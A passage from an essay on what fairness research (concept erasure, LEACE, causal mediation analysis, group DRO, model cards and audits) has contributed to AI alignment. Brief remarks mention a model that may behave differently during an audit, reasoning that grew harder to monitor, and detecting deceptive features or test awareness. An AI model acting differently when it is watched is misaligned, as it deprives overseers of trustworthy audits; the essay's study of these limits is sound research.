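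Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that debiasing word embeddings mostly hid their gender bias. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% after. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could predict the bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy after debiasing, down from 98% before.

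Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of association. They called it indirect bias and gave examples in which their method seemed to reduce it, but they did not measure it across the vocabulary. Their main test relied on the direction they had just removed. Robustness researchers made a similar mistake when they tested defences only against the attacks those defences were built to stop.

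### What concept erasure can guarantee

Concept erasure means changing a model's internal representations so that a given attribute can no longer be read from them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict gender, remove the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier on what remains. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy, which they expected because the method only guards against linear classifiers.

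Later researchers found that most of the rounds were unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection gives comparable protection and disturbs the rest of the embedding less. A proof by Belrose and colleagues in *LEACE* (2023) explains why one can be enough. If the average of the internal values is the same for every group, no linear classifier can predict group membership better than by giving everyone the same answer, and the converse is also true. This holds for the usual convex measures of a classifier's error. With two groups, the averages differ along a single direction, so a method has to remove only that one.

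There are many ways to make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the internal values least, as measured by the mean squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to measure how much language models rely on grammar. They erased information about parts of speech at every layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. Its prediction error rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.62. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.16, worse than guessing words from their frequency alone. Someone with only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depended on grammar. This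 result is useful to interpretability researchers, who often remove something from a model to test whether the model relies on it.

The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a language model's internal values for short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they measured how much more often the classifier correctly identified people of one gender than the other, and they combined these gaps into one figure.

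| | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the classifier fitted again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gender gap, probably because LEACE equalises the averages for women and men over the whole dataset, while the gap compares them within a profession. Suppose one internal value is a point higher for women than for men among nurses, and a point lower among surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, the overall averages for women and men are equal and LEACE has nothing to remove, but the value can still be used to predict gender among nurses.

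Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this in 2020 and trained each new classifier on people from a single profession to reduce it. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which mainly uses LEACE for erasure, contrasts a guarantee over a whole dataset with one that holds within each category of a task.

An alignment researcher might want to erase a model's awareness that someone is testing it, to see whether it behaves differently. The limits above would matter a great deal here, because the model might store that awareness in a form no linear classifier can read, or reveal it only in certain situations. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can reliably erase a concept from every possible classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint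 would learn to get around it.

### From gender bias to stored facts

Zhang and Nanda credit activation patching to a 2020 paper by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The paper borrows mediation analysis from statistics, where it is used to separate a direct effect from an indirect one. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron in a language model as the intermediate step, like the aspirin, and measured how much of the input's effect on the output passed through it.

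Researchers gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that" and found that the next word had a 3.1% probability of being "he" and a 22.4% probability of being "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".

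Much of the bias passed through relatively few components, and larger models were more biased. Some components also amplified one another's effects, which testing them one at a time could miss.

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a similar method called causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second sentence. As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it, researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", which makes the right answer less likely. They then look for internal values that, when restored, make that answer more likely again.

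Tracing pointed to the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then rewrote facts by changing the model's weights, and their edits worked best in about the same place. They took this as confirmation, although a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored where they made the change. Precise edits are attractive because ordinary retraining can also disrupt what a model knows about other subjects. On one model, retraining always taught the new fact, but the model got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong afterwards.

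*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis", so the connection between the gender study and later work is fairly clear. It is less clear how much credit fairness research deserves. Statisticians developed mediation analysis, and Vig and colleagues called gender bias a case study for a method that could be applied to other behaviour. Fairness researchers supplied a good first problem, with pairs of sentences that differ in one word and a numerical measure of the model's bias.

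### Bias as a test case

Such biases are useful test cases because ordinary language models already have them. Researchers do not have to plant them, the way Adebayo and colleagues planted hospital tags in X-rays, and can measure them by swapping a name or a pronoun. A tool that is said to find and remove unwanted behaviour should be able to find and remove these biases.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a task of this type to test interpretability on a practical problem. Their method traces a model's behaviour to features from a sparse autoencoder, which are easier to understand than single neurons. A person then reads descriptions of the features that affect a classifier and switches off those that should not matter, such as features that respond to gender in a classifier that predicts someone's profession. Marks and colleagues report that this helps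 a classifier generalise beyond its training data.

The same approach could help with alignment, where a developer may lack examples in which good and bad reasons lead to different answers. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a developer cannot tell from the data whether a classifier has learned professions or gender, but might be able to tell by looking at the classifier's features. A developer who cannot judge whether a model's answers are honest might look for features connected with deception. But someone has to recognise the bad feature, which is easier when the feature is "mentions a woman" than when it is a goal nobody anticipated.

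Karvonen and Marks applied the idea to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They found directions inside language models that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed job applicants. The method resembles what Bolukbasi and colleagues did to word embeddings, but it acts on a model while it is making a decision. Alignment researchers can learn from such a study whether changing a model's activations still works when the prompt becomes longer and more realistic.

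These tests have the same weakness as most of the evidence on interpretability tools. The researchers knew which attribute to look for, and the models were not concealing it. A tool that fails to detect gender bias is unlikely to catch a deceptive model, so the tests can help rule tools out, but passing them does not show that a tool would catch one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Fairness researchers also helped develop training methods that protect small groups. Ordinary training minimises average error, so the resulting model may do badly on a group that makes up little of the data. Suppose 95% of patients belong to one group. A model with error rates of 2% in that group and 30% in the other averages 3.4%. One with error rates of 5% and 8% averages 5.2%, so ordinary training selects the first.

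Group distributionally robust optimisation prefers the second, because it minimises the error of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | group g ].

This has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses a group instead of changing pixels. MaxMin-RLHF, a method cited in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), applies the idea to training on human feedback by improving the model for the people whose preferences it serves worst.

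It could also reduce rare failures, but the standard version requires someone to label the groups in advance. Here the groups would be the situations that make a model misbehave, and a developer who knew those would already have solved much of the problem.

### Model cards and audits

In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, a short document describing what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. If a face recognition system were accurate on average but much less accurate for dark-skinned women, its card would have to report the difference.

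AI companies now publish longer documents called system cards. The one for GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is very different from reporting accuracy by skin colour, but in both cases the developer states a model's known faults when releasing it. The contents of both documents also depend on what the developer chooses to test.

Outside audits can partly make up for that. ProPublica's investigation was one, and because the newsroom published its data, Chouldechova could analyse the records of 6,150 defendants and explain the result. Later tests of hiring models follow the design of an experiment published in 2004, in which economists sent employers fictitious résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans.

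Language models are harder to audit. Anthis, Lum and colleagues note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that outsiders seldom know what data went into a model or what people ask it. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of historical figures who had almost all been white men, outsiders could not find out how the system had arrived at them. Auditing for alignment is harder still because a model may behave differently during an audit. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could do this when told to.

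Model cards and audits may be among fairness researchers' most important contributions to safety, but they add little to the total work done on alignment because they do not replace any alignment research. The same was true of the public demands that Critch hoped fairness research would support.

### The objection that fairness is about decisions

Most fairness research concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. The definitions above require a group, a decision and a true outcome to compare the decision with. False positive rates and base rates are therefore undefined for a system that quietly pursues its own goals.

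The definitions fit language models poorly even when the question is fairness. Anthis and colleagues review the main ones and argue that each breaks down for a general-purpose model. One approach is to keep sensitive attributes out of the data. A bank can delete a gender column, but nobody can remove gender from billions of sentences without damaging them, and models can guess it from writing style anyway. Another approach is to equalise error rates between groups, but the right groups and outcomes depend on the use. A lender may need a model that ignores gender, while a doctor may need one that considers pregnancy. Two models that are each fair can also produce unfair results when combined.

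Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop these arguments mathematically, and that new definitions might avoid the problems. They also think testing for fairness in particular uses is still worthwhile. But their argument makes it hard to defend a high transfer weight for the research on definitions. If a standard designed for lending does not apply to how a chatbot treats its users, it is even less likely to help with the chatbot's goals.

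The contributions that carried over to alignment mostly avoid this objection. Mediation analysis and concept erasure work on any attribute that researchers can label, and a biased classifier is a useful test whether or not anyone can define fairness in general. Alignment research now gives some help to fairness research too, though this does not count as a contribution to alignment. Anthis and colleagues see an opportunity for fairness researchers to use alignment methods, including training on human feedback and on written principles.

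These contributions come from a small part of the fairness literature, and fairness researchers share the credit for several of them with statisticians and language researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 fairness papers, and alignment researchers would have needed to write 100 papers to replace what they took from them. The average fairness paper would then have a weight of 0.01 alignment papers. If there are 3,000 core alignment papers, adding the whole fairness literature at that weight would lower the value of the next alignment paper by about 3%.
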